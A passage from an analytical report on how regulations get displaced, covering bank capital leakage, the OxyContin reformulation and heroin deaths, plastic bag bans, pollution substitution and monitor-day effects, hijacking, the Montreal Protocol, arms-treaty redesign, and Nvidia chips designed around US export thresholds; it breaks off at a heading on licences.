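The comparison is weaker than it looks because the estimate for lending standards, 0.3 points, has a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 1.2, close to the estimate for capital rules. The way foreign banks were organised provides better support. After a capital tightening, the increase was about 3.3 points where foreign banks had no subsidiaries in the country. The estimates imply almost no increase where they operated only through subsidiaries, which fall under local capital rules.

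Regulators try to close this gap through reciprocity. Suppose Britain adds one percentage point to the capital that banks must hold against British loans. Germany's regulator then requires the same extra point from German banks on their British loans, including those made by their London branches. Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the 2007–2009 financial crisis, provides for reciprocity on increases of up to 2.5 percentage points.

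A simpler remedy would be to make each foreign bank choose between a branch and a subsidiary, but this would prevent only part of the displacement. It would stop a bank from shifting loans from its subsidiary to its branch or back. Aiyar and colleagues found that branches with a sister subsidiary in Britain responded about twice as strongly as other branches. The other branches also responded, because they were competing for customers, and the remedy would not prevent that competition.

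International banks can also choose which of their offices makes a loan. Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Loan Location Decisions by Multinational Banks*, studied 214,230 contributions to cross-border loans by 42 banking groups from 1999 to 2014. For each contribution, they compared the country the bank chose with the other countries where it had an office. A typical office had an 18% chance of making the loan. If capital rules in its country were one standard deviation stricter on the index they used, that chance would fall to about 15%.

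Lending from an office outside the borrower's country has a drawback, because staff in that country usually know more about the borrower. Banks therefore responded more to capital rules when the borrower had a public credit rating, which staff in any office can read. As with carbon leakage, activity moved more where it was easier to move.

The effect appeared in 1999–2006 but not in 2007–2014. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues attribute the change to banks having more capital in the later period, since well-capitalised groups had responded less all along. So a forecaster needs to know how close banks are to the minimum capital requirement as well as how strict it is.

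### American corporate loans sold to non-banks

Reciprocity can't cover non-bank lenders, which regulators sometimes call shadow banks. These include insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and funds that buy loans. They lend without taking insured deposits, so bank capital rules do not apply to them.

*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) found that banks with less capital were more likely to sell their shares of large corporate loans. It used a confidential American register of loans shared by several lenders, which records who holds each share every year after the loan is made. The study compared banks that held shares of the same loan at the same time. Bad news about the borrower would affect all of those banks, so it could not explain why the ones with less capital were more likely to sell.

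A bank's capital might still be low for reasons that also make it sell corporate loans. To deal with this, the researchers used surprises in the American version of Basel III, which regulators proposed in June 2012. One concerned mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a bank to fees for collecting payments on other lenders' mortgages. Under the proposal, these rights could count for at most 10% of a bank's common equity, down from 50%. This left banks with large servicing businesses short of capital for a reason unrelated to their corporate loans.

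In the following quarter, banks with above-median servicing rights were 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points more likely to reduce their share of a given loan, a large difference compared with the average chance of 2.5%. When the lenders included such a bank, the share held by non-banks rose by about 0.6 percentage points more than in other loans.

Selling a loan doesn't reduce lending, because the buyer now holds the loan. Whether the sale displaces lending to unregulated firms depends on who the buyer is. Between 2002 and 2014, non-banks bought about two thirds of the term loan shares that American banks sold in transactions with a single identifiable buyer. Credit lines, which companies can draw on whenever they need cash, were under the same capital rules, but other banks bought 92% of them. Few non-banks wanted credit lines because deposits make it easier for a bank to supply cash at short notice.

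Irani and colleagues then followed loans outstanding at the end of 2006 through the financial crisis. They separated non-banks whose investors could withdraw money quickly, such as hedge funds and broker-dealers, from insurers and pension funds, whose obligations are long-term and predictable. The average chance that a loan had left the register by the end of 2008 was 66%, and it was 4.2 percentage points higher for each additional ten percentage points of the loan held by the first group. A larger share held by insurers and pension funds made no such difference.

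Borrowers did not make up the loss with other shared loans. Among listed companies, those that relied more on non-banks also cut employment. Loans with more non-bank holders fell further in price, although the price data cover only 116 loans.

This part of the study is less certain than the part about sales, because loans were not randomly assigned to non-banks. Irani and colleagues found no sign that non-banks had picked worse borrowers, but they could not rule it out. There is also little data for detecting an effect, because hedge funds and similar investors held only 2% of the average loan, and insurers and pension funds 0.6%. Funds that package corporate loans into securities were the largest non-bank holders, but the researchers put them in neither group because they did not know when the funds' debts fell due.

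### Moving a loan without moving its risk

How much leakage matters depends on the purpose of the capital requirement. If the aim is to slow a lending boom, every loan that moves to a foreign branch reduces the requirement's effect. A requirement meant to make British banks safer can succeed even when all the lending moves, as long as the risk of losses moves too.

Before 2008, much of the risk on loans that banks sold stayed with the banks. In securitisation, a bank sells loans to a separate company, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. Suppose a bank holds £8 of capital against £100 of loans, then sells the loans this way and guarantees that the investors will be repaid. If the rules require no capital for the guarantee, the bank's required capital falls by £8. But if borrowers default on £5, the bank still has to pay that £5, just as if it had kept the loans.

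Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) showed that banks had made such arrangements on a large scale. The loans left the banks' balance sheets, but because of the guarantees, the banks still bore most of the losses in the crisis. A regulator who counted only loans on balance sheets would have wrongly concluded that the banking system was becoming safer.

The American loan sales were different, because the buyers were independent of the banks. Irani and colleagues found almost no link between a bank's capital and transfers to non-banks in the same group. But risk can still return to banks, because non-banks in this market often borrow from them. If a bank sells a £100 loan to a fund and lends the fund £60 to buy it, displacement of the loan is 100%, but the fund's investors bear only the first £40 of any loss and the bank bears the rest.

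Even when the risk does leave the banks, the harm per pound of lending can rise or fall. A corporate loan may be safer with an insurer that has long-term obligations than with a thinly capitalised bank, but it may be less safe with a fund that has to sell when its investors panic. The harm-weighted rate is therefore uncertain even where the register shows exactly who bought each loan.

### How much of private credit's growth capital rules explain

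Private credit usually means loans that investment funds negotiate directly with companies. Its growth is commonly attributed to capital rules driving banks out. The American register covers a neighbouring market, in which banks arrange the loans. The non-bank share of term loans in that market rose from about 20% in 1993 to 70% in 2014, with the fastest increase between 2002 and 2006, before Basel III existed.

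Irani and colleagues estimate that the non-bank share of a loan was 3.25 percentage points higher when the capital ratio of the banks in it was 2.1 points lower. At that rate, explaining a 50-point rise in the non-bank share would require capital ratios to fall by about 32 points, more than twice the average bank's entire ratio in 2012. Differences in capital between banks therefore explain only a small part of the trend.

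That doesn't show how much the rules themselves contributed. The study compares loans in the same year, so its estimate would miss the effect of a stricter rule that made every bank retreat equally. The study also cites other explanations, including better technology for pricing loans and supervisors' guidance against lending to heavily indebted companies. The guidance is also regulation, but relaxing capital requirements would not undo its effect.

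Estimates for whole banking systems help to put a limit on how much capital rules reduce bank lending. D'Amario, De-Ramon and Francis (2026), in *The economic effects of changes to bank capital regulation*, modelled British banks from 1991 to 2023. They identified unexpected increases in required capital using the Bank of England's stress tests, which check whether banks could survive a hypothetical recession. The 2015 test raised banks' capital ratio by about 0.34 percentage points and reduced their lending to companies by roughly 0.6%. That is about 1.8% for each percentage point of capital, far less than the 5.7 to 8 points that Aiyar and colleagues found for single banks.

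The two results are compatible because customers can find fewer lenders offering cheaper loans when the requirement rises for every bank. The studies also measure capital differently, so the size of the gap is approximate.

The smaller figure, a 1.8% fall in lending for each percentage point, is the better guide to private credit. If capital requirements rose by five percentage points for every bank, banks would lend companies about 9% less. If private credit funds replaced all of that lending, they would gain about £9 for every £100 that banks had been lending, and any growth beyond that would need another explanation.

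This limit is uncertain. D'Amario and colleagues measured unexpected changes, whereas banks had years to prepare for Basel III. Their model also tracks total bank lending, and a small fall in the total could hide a large cut in loans to the riskiest companies. Those loans carry the highest capital charges, and those companies may be the ones that turn to private credit.

Better evidence would come from where and when private credit grew. If capital rules were the main cause, funds should have taken the most lending from banks close to their minimum capital requirement, in the types of loan with the highest requirements, and soon after those requirements rose. If funds took as much from banks with ample spare capital, easing the rules would bring little of the lending back.

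## Switching to substitutes: opioids, plastic bags, pollutants and aircraft hijacking

A company that borrows from a fund instead of a bank gets much the same loan, but when people switch to a different product or method, the replacement may be far more or far less harmful than the original. The 2010 change to the painkiller OxyContin is probably the best-documented case of a harmful switch.

### From OxyContin to heroin

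OxyContin is a brand of the opioid oxycodone that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill releases its dose over twelve hours, but crushing the original version released the whole dose at once, and many people snorted or injected it. In April 2010 the company introduced a pill that is hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one. No law banned the old pill, but the effect was much the same. Only Purdue made it, so no other company could supply it, and any displacement had to come from users switching drugs.

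National trends can't isolate the new pill's effect, because states were tightening other opioid rules at about the same time. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compares states. Before the change, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, so the new pill should have had a larger effect in Rhode Island. Without it, heroin deaths in these states would plausibly have stayed on their earlier trends, because before 2010 a state's heroin death rate had almost no relation to its OxyContin misuse (a correlation of 0.019). From 2011, heroin deaths rose fastest where misuse had been highest.

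Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% nationally after the pill's reformulation. For each percentage point of earlier misuse, a state's misuse rate fell by 0.8 points and its heroin death rate in 2013 was 2.5 per 100,000 higher than it would otherwise have been. A fall of 0.8 points is 800 fewer people misusing OxyContin per 100,000, so about three more people a year died from heroin for every 1,000 fewer who misused OxyContin. The reformulation could have saved lives overall only if it prevented more than three other overdose deaths a year for every 1,000 fewer people misusing the drug.

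Reformulating OxyContin does not seem to have reduced overdose deaths. Deaths from prescription opioids may have fallen a little, but the estimates are noisy. Total overdose deaths did not change significantly, and the central estimates point to a small increase. Measured in deaths, the harm-weighted displacement rate was therefore around 100%, with a wide margin of error. Alpert and colleagues could not tell whether few people had switched and died at a high rate or many had switched and died at a lower one. They cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third had replaced it with other drugs. Of those, 70% had moved to heroin, or about 23% of everyone surveyed.

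Several checks support the link to the new pill. The result barely changes without Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely. Misuse of painkillers in general does not predict a rise in heroin deaths, and cocaine deaths did not jump in the same way. The heroin death rate rose by 101% nationally between 2010 and 2013, and Alpert and colleagues calculate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill. This national estimate is less certain because it extends the pattern among states to a hypothetical state where nobody misused OxyContin.

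Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked instead for the month when each trend changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month, more steeply in places where heroin and opioids had been easier to get. They conclude that one heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. Both studies depend on how death certificates record drugs, so the second result is only a partial check on the first. Still, a change in the month after the old pill disappeared is hard to explain by anything other than the reformulation.

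### The longer-run effect

Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found that the effects of the reformulation worsened over time. They estimate that the new pill added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling the rate they would have expected without it. There had been reason to hope for improvement, since a pill that is harder to abuse should create fewer new users, even if existing users switch to heroin.

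Most of the later deaths involved fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. From 2013, deaths from synthetic opioids rose fastest in the states that had had the most OxyContin misuse. Cocaine deaths rose there later, but almost entirely those that also involved a synthetic opioid. Powell and Pacula argue that the new pill sent customers into the illegal market, dealers met the extra demand by using fentanyl as a cheap filler in heroin, and fentanyl then spread to cocaine. They also looked for the expected fall in new users, but first-time admissions for heroin treatment rose faster in the states with more OxyContin misuse.

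The figure of 11.6 is 20.4 × 0.567. In 2017, each percentage point of earlier misuse went with 20.4 more overdose deaths per 100,000, and the average misuse rate had been 0.567%. The calculation again assumes that the pattern continues down to zero misuse. It also implies that overdose deaths would have gradually fallen after 2010, which Powell and Pacula acknowledge may come from extrapolating too far.

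Geography may also bias the comparison. Fentanyl spread first in the eastern United States, where dealers sold heroin as a white powder that is easy to mix with it. If those states also had more OxyContin misuse, the comparison attributes to the new pill some deaths that fentanyl would have caused anyway. The evidence that the harm grew after 2013 is fairly good, but the estimated size of the long-run effect could be far off.

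An evaluation that ended in 2013 would have found that the change had little effect on total deaths. It would have missed the sellers' response, because they took several years to change what they sold.

### Plastic bags

Between 2008 and 2015 many Californian cities and counties banned thin plastic carryout bags and made shops charge for paper ones. The bans did not cover bin bags, and many people had been lining their bins with carryout bags. The working paper *Bag “Leakage”* (Taylor, 2017) used shops' sales records to compare places that already had a ban with places that adopted one later. Bin-bag sales in the two groups had moved together before the bans.

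The published version, *Bag leakage*, estimates that the bans eliminated 40 million pounds of plastic carryout bags and led people to buy 12 million more pounds of bin bags. The displacement rate for plastic is thus 30%. The table's sales figures come from the published version, and its weights are calculated from measurements in the working paper.

| Bin bag | Rise in sales | Weight relative to a carryout bag |
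|---|---|---|
| Small | 120% | 1.3 times |
| Medium | 64% | 2.4 times |
| Tall kitchen | 6% | 4.6 times |

Sales rose most for the bags closest in size to the banned ones. A separate Californian study, described in the University of Georgia's *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales*, also found large increases for small bags (55% to 75% for one size and 87% to 110% for the next) and little change for kitchen bags. In Taylor's results, people had been reusing only 12% to 22% of carryout bags as bin bags, but replacing them offset 30% of the plastic saved because the replacements are heavier.

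This displacement rate is among the easiest to calculate, because both sides are pounds of plastic and shops record nearly every sale. But it rises to about 180% by weight if paper bags are included. Taylor estimates in a working paper that the bans added 61 million pounds of paper carryout bags a year, which means 73 million pounds of new bags replaced 40 million pounds of old ones. A city that mainly wants less plastic in the sea can still regard the ban as a success, because paper breaks down, but the ban may have done net harm if the city's main concern is landfill space or the emissions from making bags.

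Shops can also switch to substitutes. A Cato Institute research brief describes Chicago's 2015 ordinance, which banned plastic bags thinner than 2.25 thousandths of an inch. Some retailers responded by giving away thicker ones. In 2017 the city replaced the ban with a seven-cent tax on every disposable carryout bag, plastic or paper, regardless of thickness. Disposable bag use then fell sharply.

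### From air to water

Factories face a similar choice about where to put their waste. Under the US Clean Air Act, when a monitor records too much pollution, the state has to clean up the county's air, and it usually concentrates on plants near that monitor. Plants often respond by installing wet scrubbers, which spray water through exhaust gas to catch the pollutants, but they then have to get rid of the dirty water. One power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality dumped the liquid waste into the Allegheny River.

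Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, looked for a switch from air to water pollution in a national register where plants report what they release into air, water and land. At regulated plants, water emissions rose by 105% and the ratio of water to air emissions rose by 177%. The ratio can reveal a switch even when a plant produces less and so releases less of everything.

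The method assumes that a county's breach of the standard is unrelated to other changes at the plant. In a 2016 draft, Gibson defends this assumption by arguing that factories and other fixed sources produce only about a quarter of particle emissions, and that officials place monitors according to where people live. Several earlier studies found no shift from air to water pollution. Gibson attributes this partly to their averaging plants near a monitor that recorded a breach with others in the county that regulators had left alone.

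The displacement rate is the share of the cut in air emissions that reappears in water. It can't be read from the 105% rise alone, because it depends on how much the plants were already releasing into air and water. Water emissions grew by a factor of 2.05 and the ratio of water to air emissions by 2.77, so if both results describe the same plants, air emissions must have changed by a factor of 2.05/2.77 = 0.74, a fall of about 26%. A plant that had been releasing 100 tonnes into the air and 10 into water would then cut air emissions by 26 tonnes and add 10.5 to the water, a displacement rate of 40%. If it had been releasing only one tonne into water, the rate would be 4%. To weigh the harm, a regulator would also need to know how harmful a tonne is in a river compared with in the air people breathe.

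Discharging into water was attractive partly because the water rules had gaps. The register covered 689 chemicals, while the main federal list of priority water pollutants had 126. Firms also used geographical gaps in the air rules. In the draft, regulating an average plant raised air emissions at the same firm's unregulated plants by 13%, which offset 57% of the firm's reductions. *Intrafirm Leakage*, which studies the Act's ozone rules, finds that such shifts and plant relocations together offset the reductions completely. Monitoring only the air emissions of regulated plants would have missed the shifts to water and to other plants.

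### Days when the monitor is off

Many American air monitors use filters that staff have to collect and take to a laboratory for analysis. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets some of them run only one day in six, on a calendar it publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and there was almost no gap when the air had recently been good.

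The key assumption is that nothing else follows this six-day cycle. This is hard to dispute, because neither the weather nor the working week does. Zou also found no gap around monitors that run every day. Where a monitor that ran every sixth day closed, the gap disappeared, even though the calendar still listed the days on which it would have run.

Zou concludes that polluters briefly held emissions down while the monitor was on, with little shift to other days. When monitors closed, pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the rest. If polluters had been moving emissions from monitored to unmonitored days, the unmonitored days should have become cleaner after the closures.

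The displacement rate was therefore close to zero, but the official record still overstated the improvement. Cutting pollution by 1.6% on one day in six lowers the average by about 0.27%, but the monitor records the full 1.6%, about six times the actual reduction. An analyst who looked only for an increase in pollution elsewhere would find none and might wrongly accept the monitor's figure.

Local governments seem to have played a part. On monitoring days, they were 10% more likely to issue public pollution warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. They are partly responsible for the penalties when a county breaches the standard, while a factory owner acting alone would have little reason to protect the whole county's record.

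More recent evidence is mixed. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covers 2014 to 2020 and finds that pollution was about 9% higher on off-days at sites that monitor one day in three, where Zou had found no significant gap. Its results were inconclusive for one-in-six sites, where Zou did find a gap. At daily sites, pollution was about 4% higher when the monitor was offline. Those sites have no scheduled days off, so the public calendar can't explain the difference. Local agencies may have switched monitors off on polluted days, or the equipment may have failed more often in dirty air.

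Zou measured pollution with minimally processed satellite data, whereas the EPA Office of Inspector General used estimates that combined satellite data with readings from the monitors themselves. A monitor contributes readings only when it is on, so the Inspector General's method could by itself create some difference between on-days and off-days. The Inspector General says the results do not show deliberate evasion at any particular site. It recommended restricting access to the calendar and regularly checking monitors against other data, and the EPA agreed to both.

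### Metal detectors and hijacking

In January 1973 American airports began screening all passengers for weapons, and hijackings fell steeply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 to test whether terrorists had switched to other attacks. They modelled the number of each type of attack using earlier numbers of every type, then tested whether the level shifted once a policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased.

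This work assumes that terrorists are rational and will switch to other kinds of attack when one becomes harder or riskier, an assumption set out in an earlier paper, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990). The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that each hijacking prevented led to one other complex attack, such as a kidnapping.

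That is a displacement rate of 100% in incidents, but the rate in deaths could be quite different, because an assassination by definition kills someone and many hijackings ended without deaths. The rate also applies only to terrorists. Many hijackers of the period wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and probably few of them took up assassination when they could no longer get a gun onto a plane, so displacement was probably lower for hijackers as a whole.

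The evidence is also thinner than its frequent citation suggests, because it rests on one policy with one starting date. In February 1973, a month after screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which would have reduced hijackings even without metal detectors. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It concluded that metal detectors do reduce hijackings but may displace terrorists to other attacks.

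### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used to be the standard coolant in fridges and car air conditioners and the propellant in many spray cans. They carry chlorine into the upper atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required all countries to phase them out.

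People kept using refrigeration, and manufacturers switched to other chemicals. These included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), most of which break down before they reach the ozone layer, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The table uses standard figures for ozone loss and for warming over a century to compare a tonne of each of two substitutes with a tonne of CFC-12, a common coolant.

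| Chemical | Ozone damage | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 100% | 100% |
| HCFC-22 | about 5.5% | about 17% |
| HFC-134a | 0% | about 13% |

If a manufacturer replaces 100 tonnes of CFC-12 with 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, the displacement rate is 100% measured in tonnes of coolant but only about 5.5% measured in ozone damage. HCFCs reduced the damage while better substitutes were developed, and the Montreal Protocol later phased them out too.

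The Montreal Protocol prevented most relocation of CFC production by covering so many countries. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a producer had little to gain by moving. Richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, such as DuPont, could expect to profit from selling the replacements. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

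Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, once widely used in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used downwind measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. They could detect the cheating because they measure CFC-11 in the atmosphere, where it mixes and lasts for decades, so falsifying production reports or waiting for inspectors to leave doesn't hide it.

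The new harm came from HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. A tonne of HFC-134a causes about as much warming over a century as 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. CFC-12 causes much more, so the switch helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But HFC use grew quickly as more people bought air conditioners, and the treaty did not limit it because HFCs do not damage ozone. Part of the harm was avoidable, because some fridges already ran on hydrocarbons or ammonia, which cause very little warming.

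In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments agreed to cut HFC use by at least 80% over the following three decades. Many carmakers have changed coolant again, to one that causes little warming but breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. Scientists disagree about how much that matters.

### What separates good from bad substitution

The biggest difference between CFCs and OxyContin is whether the harmful property was also the one people wanted. Fridge buyers want cold food and don't care about chlorine, so chemists could remove the chlorine and still satisfy them. People who crushed OxyContin pills wanted a large dose quickly, which is also what kills, so any substitute that satisfied them was likely to be dangerous too. By the same test, Britain's soft drinks levy was a good candidate for harmless substitution, because manufacturers can make a drink taste sweet with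 less sugar.

The effect of a restriction also depends on which substitute is easiest to get when it begins. For many OxyContin users in 2010, that was heroin, which was cheap and already on sale. Treatment with medication was a safer alternative, and Alpert and colleagues argue that policies of this kind are likely to work better than restrictions where close substitutes exist. They also suggest restricting a drug together with its substitutes, as Chicago's tax did with bags. That is much harder for heroin, which was already illegal.

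As with vaping and smoking, a forecaster can calculate how much switching would cause a rule to do net harm. About 18 tonnes of a substitute like HCFC-22 would do as much ozone damage as each tonne of CFC-12 removed. The forecaster needs to repeat the calculation as the market changes, because a level of switching to heroin that was tolerable in 2010 would have been far too high once dealers began adding fentanyl.

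## Redesign around a technical limit: warships, missiles and AI chips

Fridge makers responded to the limits on CFCs by switching to another chemical. When a rule limits a number on a specification sheet, a manufacturer may instead be able to redesign the same product so that the measured figure falls just below the limit, then improve the features the rule doesn't cover.

Governments also redesign weapons around the limits in arms treaties they sign. Three treaties show how much of a limit's effect redesign can undo, although in each case it is hard to know what the countries would have built without the limit.

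### Cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to build almost no battleships for ten years, and to limit later ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The treaty also limited cruisers, the smaller warships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit their number.

Most British cruisers of the First World War displaced 4,000 to 5,500 tons. Between the treaty and the Second World War, the five navies built nearly 60 cruisers with guns of about 8 inches, and all but a few displaced close to 10,000 tons. The treaty's definition of tonnage left out fuel, so designers could extend a ship's range without increasing its official tonnage. Italy broke the 10,000-ton limit with its Zara class, which displaced more than 11,000 tons.

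In 1930 the London Naval Treaty limited the United States to 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12, but it let them build other cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches. Japan built four large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. In 1939, after leaving the treaties, it began replacing the guns on each ship with ten 8-inch guns.

Navies would have built some of these cruisers without the limit. Britain already had a few cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons, which is partly why the negotiators chose that figure, and the American and Japanese navies wanted long-range ships for the Pacific. But the limit seems to have become a target, because no navy wanted a cruiser weaker than the largest its rivals could legally build.

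The treaty still prevented a lot of construction. The United States gave up six battleships and six battlecruisers of about 43,000 tons each, or roughly 520,000 tons in total. Even if the treaty caused the United States to build all 18 of its later heavy cruisers, they replaced at most 180,000 tons, or 35% of the tonnage given up. Adding the two aircraft carriers converted from unfinished battlecruisers raises that share to about 47%. The true share could be higher if Congress would have cancelled some of the big ships anyway. The limit on battleship size also held back at least Japan, which began a battleship of more than 60,000 tons within a year of the treaty's expiry.

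### More warheads on each missile

SALT I, signed in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped launchers on submarines. Negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads each missile carried, which satellites could not see.

The United States put three warheads, each with its own target, on 550 of its land-based missiles. It also fitted 496 submarine tubes with missiles that carried about ten warheads each. These 1,046 launchers could previously hit one target each, and could now hit about 6,600 in total. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s, and by the end of the decade its largest missile could carry ten warheads.

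The first American missiles with several independently aimed warheads entered service in 1970, two years before the freeze, and were originally meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The freeze probably made them more attractive, because adding warheads became the easiest way to expand a missile force, but nobody can say how many of the extra warheads it caused.

The first agreement did stop the growth in launchers. The Soviet Union added about 200 silos a year in the late 1960s, although construction had slowed before the signing. More silos could have held more of the new multi-warhead missiles. A second agreement, in 1979, limited the number of warheads on each type of missile. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries largely kept to it for several years.

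### Nuclear tests underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, largely because seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake and the two sides could not agree on inspections.

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out fewer than 600 tests before the treaty. They carried out nearly 1,200 afterwards, all underground. The treaty failed if its aim was to stop countries developing new weapons.

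The result for fallout was very different. Radioactive carbon in the northern atmosphere had roughly doubled by the time the treaty took effect, and then declined for decades. Some underground tests leaked, and France and China, which had not signed, kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But a typical underground test released a tiny fraction of the fallout of a test in the air, so the harm-weighted displacement rate was close to zero even though testing continued.

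Some of the move underground would probably have happened anyway, because the United States had already carried out a fully contained underground test in 1957 and the public was alarmed about fallout. The treaty made the change permanent for its members and also ended the largest explosions. The biggest Soviet test in the air, in 1961, was about ten times as powerful as any later underground test.

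### The 2022 chip rule and the A800

American controls on AI chips have gone through several rounds of limit and redesign within four years. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began in October 2022 with limits on chips sold to China. The text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers a chip only if it meets both of two conditions:

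- It can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Its performance score is 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was selling the A100, which performs 312 trillion and scores 4,992. The A100 also exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Exporters needed a licence for such a chip, and the bureau would normally refuse to grant one.

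The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so lowering one figure was enough to avoid it. Nvidia kept the A100's computing speed, cut its data speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800. It then did the same with the newer H100 and called the result the H800. Reported figures for the H800's data speed differ, but all are below 600 gigabytes a second. The H800 was legal to export even though its performance score, about 15,800, was more than three times the limit.

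The data speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. Suppose the chips spend 100 milliseconds of each training step calculating and 20 milliseconds exchanging data. Cutting the data speed by a third raises the exchange time to 30 milliseconds. If the chips wait for the data, the step takes 130 milliseconds instead of 120, or about 8% longer. If they keep calculating while the data travels, the step takes 100 milliseconds at either speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote software that kept the chips calculating during these exchanges when it trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

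### The 2023 rule and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-speed condition. The rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, kept the performance score and added a second criterion, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau wanted to catch chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI. The table combines the rule's two tiers for data-centre chips.

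| Performance score | Density at which the control applies |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

The density criterion stops a manufacturer from avoiding the control by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones. For example, a manufacturer could split an 800-square-millimetre chip that scores 6,400 into four chips that score 1,600 each. All four would be below 4,800, but each would have a density of 8, so the control would still apply. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes the change as a cut in the performance limit from 4,800 to 1,600. That overstates the change, because a chip that scores between 1,600 and 2,400 is covered only if it is also dense enough.

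Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, so its density (score divided by area) is 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold that would apply to it. It has only 15% of the H100's raw computing speed, but its memory is faster. The speed at which it exchanges data with other chips went back up to 900 gigabytes a second, since the rule no longer counted that.

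Fast memory matters most for inference. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip must read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. If these take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 reads them in 17.5 milliseconds at 4 terabytes a second, while the H100 takes 20.9 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes a second. The H20 is about 20% faster when memory is the bottleneck, which matches the advantage reported by IFP, a think tank that campaigned against exporting the chip. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then use each reading of the parameters for all of them, and computing speed matters more.

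How much of the restriction Nvidia undid therefore depends on how buyers use the chips. Suppose a company that wanted 100 H100s buys 100 H20s instead. The displacement rate is 100% by number of chips, 15% by raw computing speed and about 120% by inference speed. In 2022 inference was a small part of developing a model. IFP argues that it has since become central, because developers use it to generate training data, to let models practise on problems and to give finished models more time to reason.

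### Telling redesign from line-drawing

Regulators often look at existing products before choosing a limit, so a chip can fall just below the limit without having been designed to. The scores below come from the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | Score | Nearest line | Gap | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 4,800 (2022) | 4% above | Chip |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2,400 (2023) | 1% below | Line |
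| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 21,000 (2026) | 0.4% below | Chip |

AMD's chip is the closest to a limit, but it was already on sale when the bureau set that limit above it. Only the H20 shows a manufacturer designing to a limit. To measure redesign, an analyst should therefore count only products that appeared after the rule and check whether features the rule did not restrict improved at the same time.

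### Licences and rented computing

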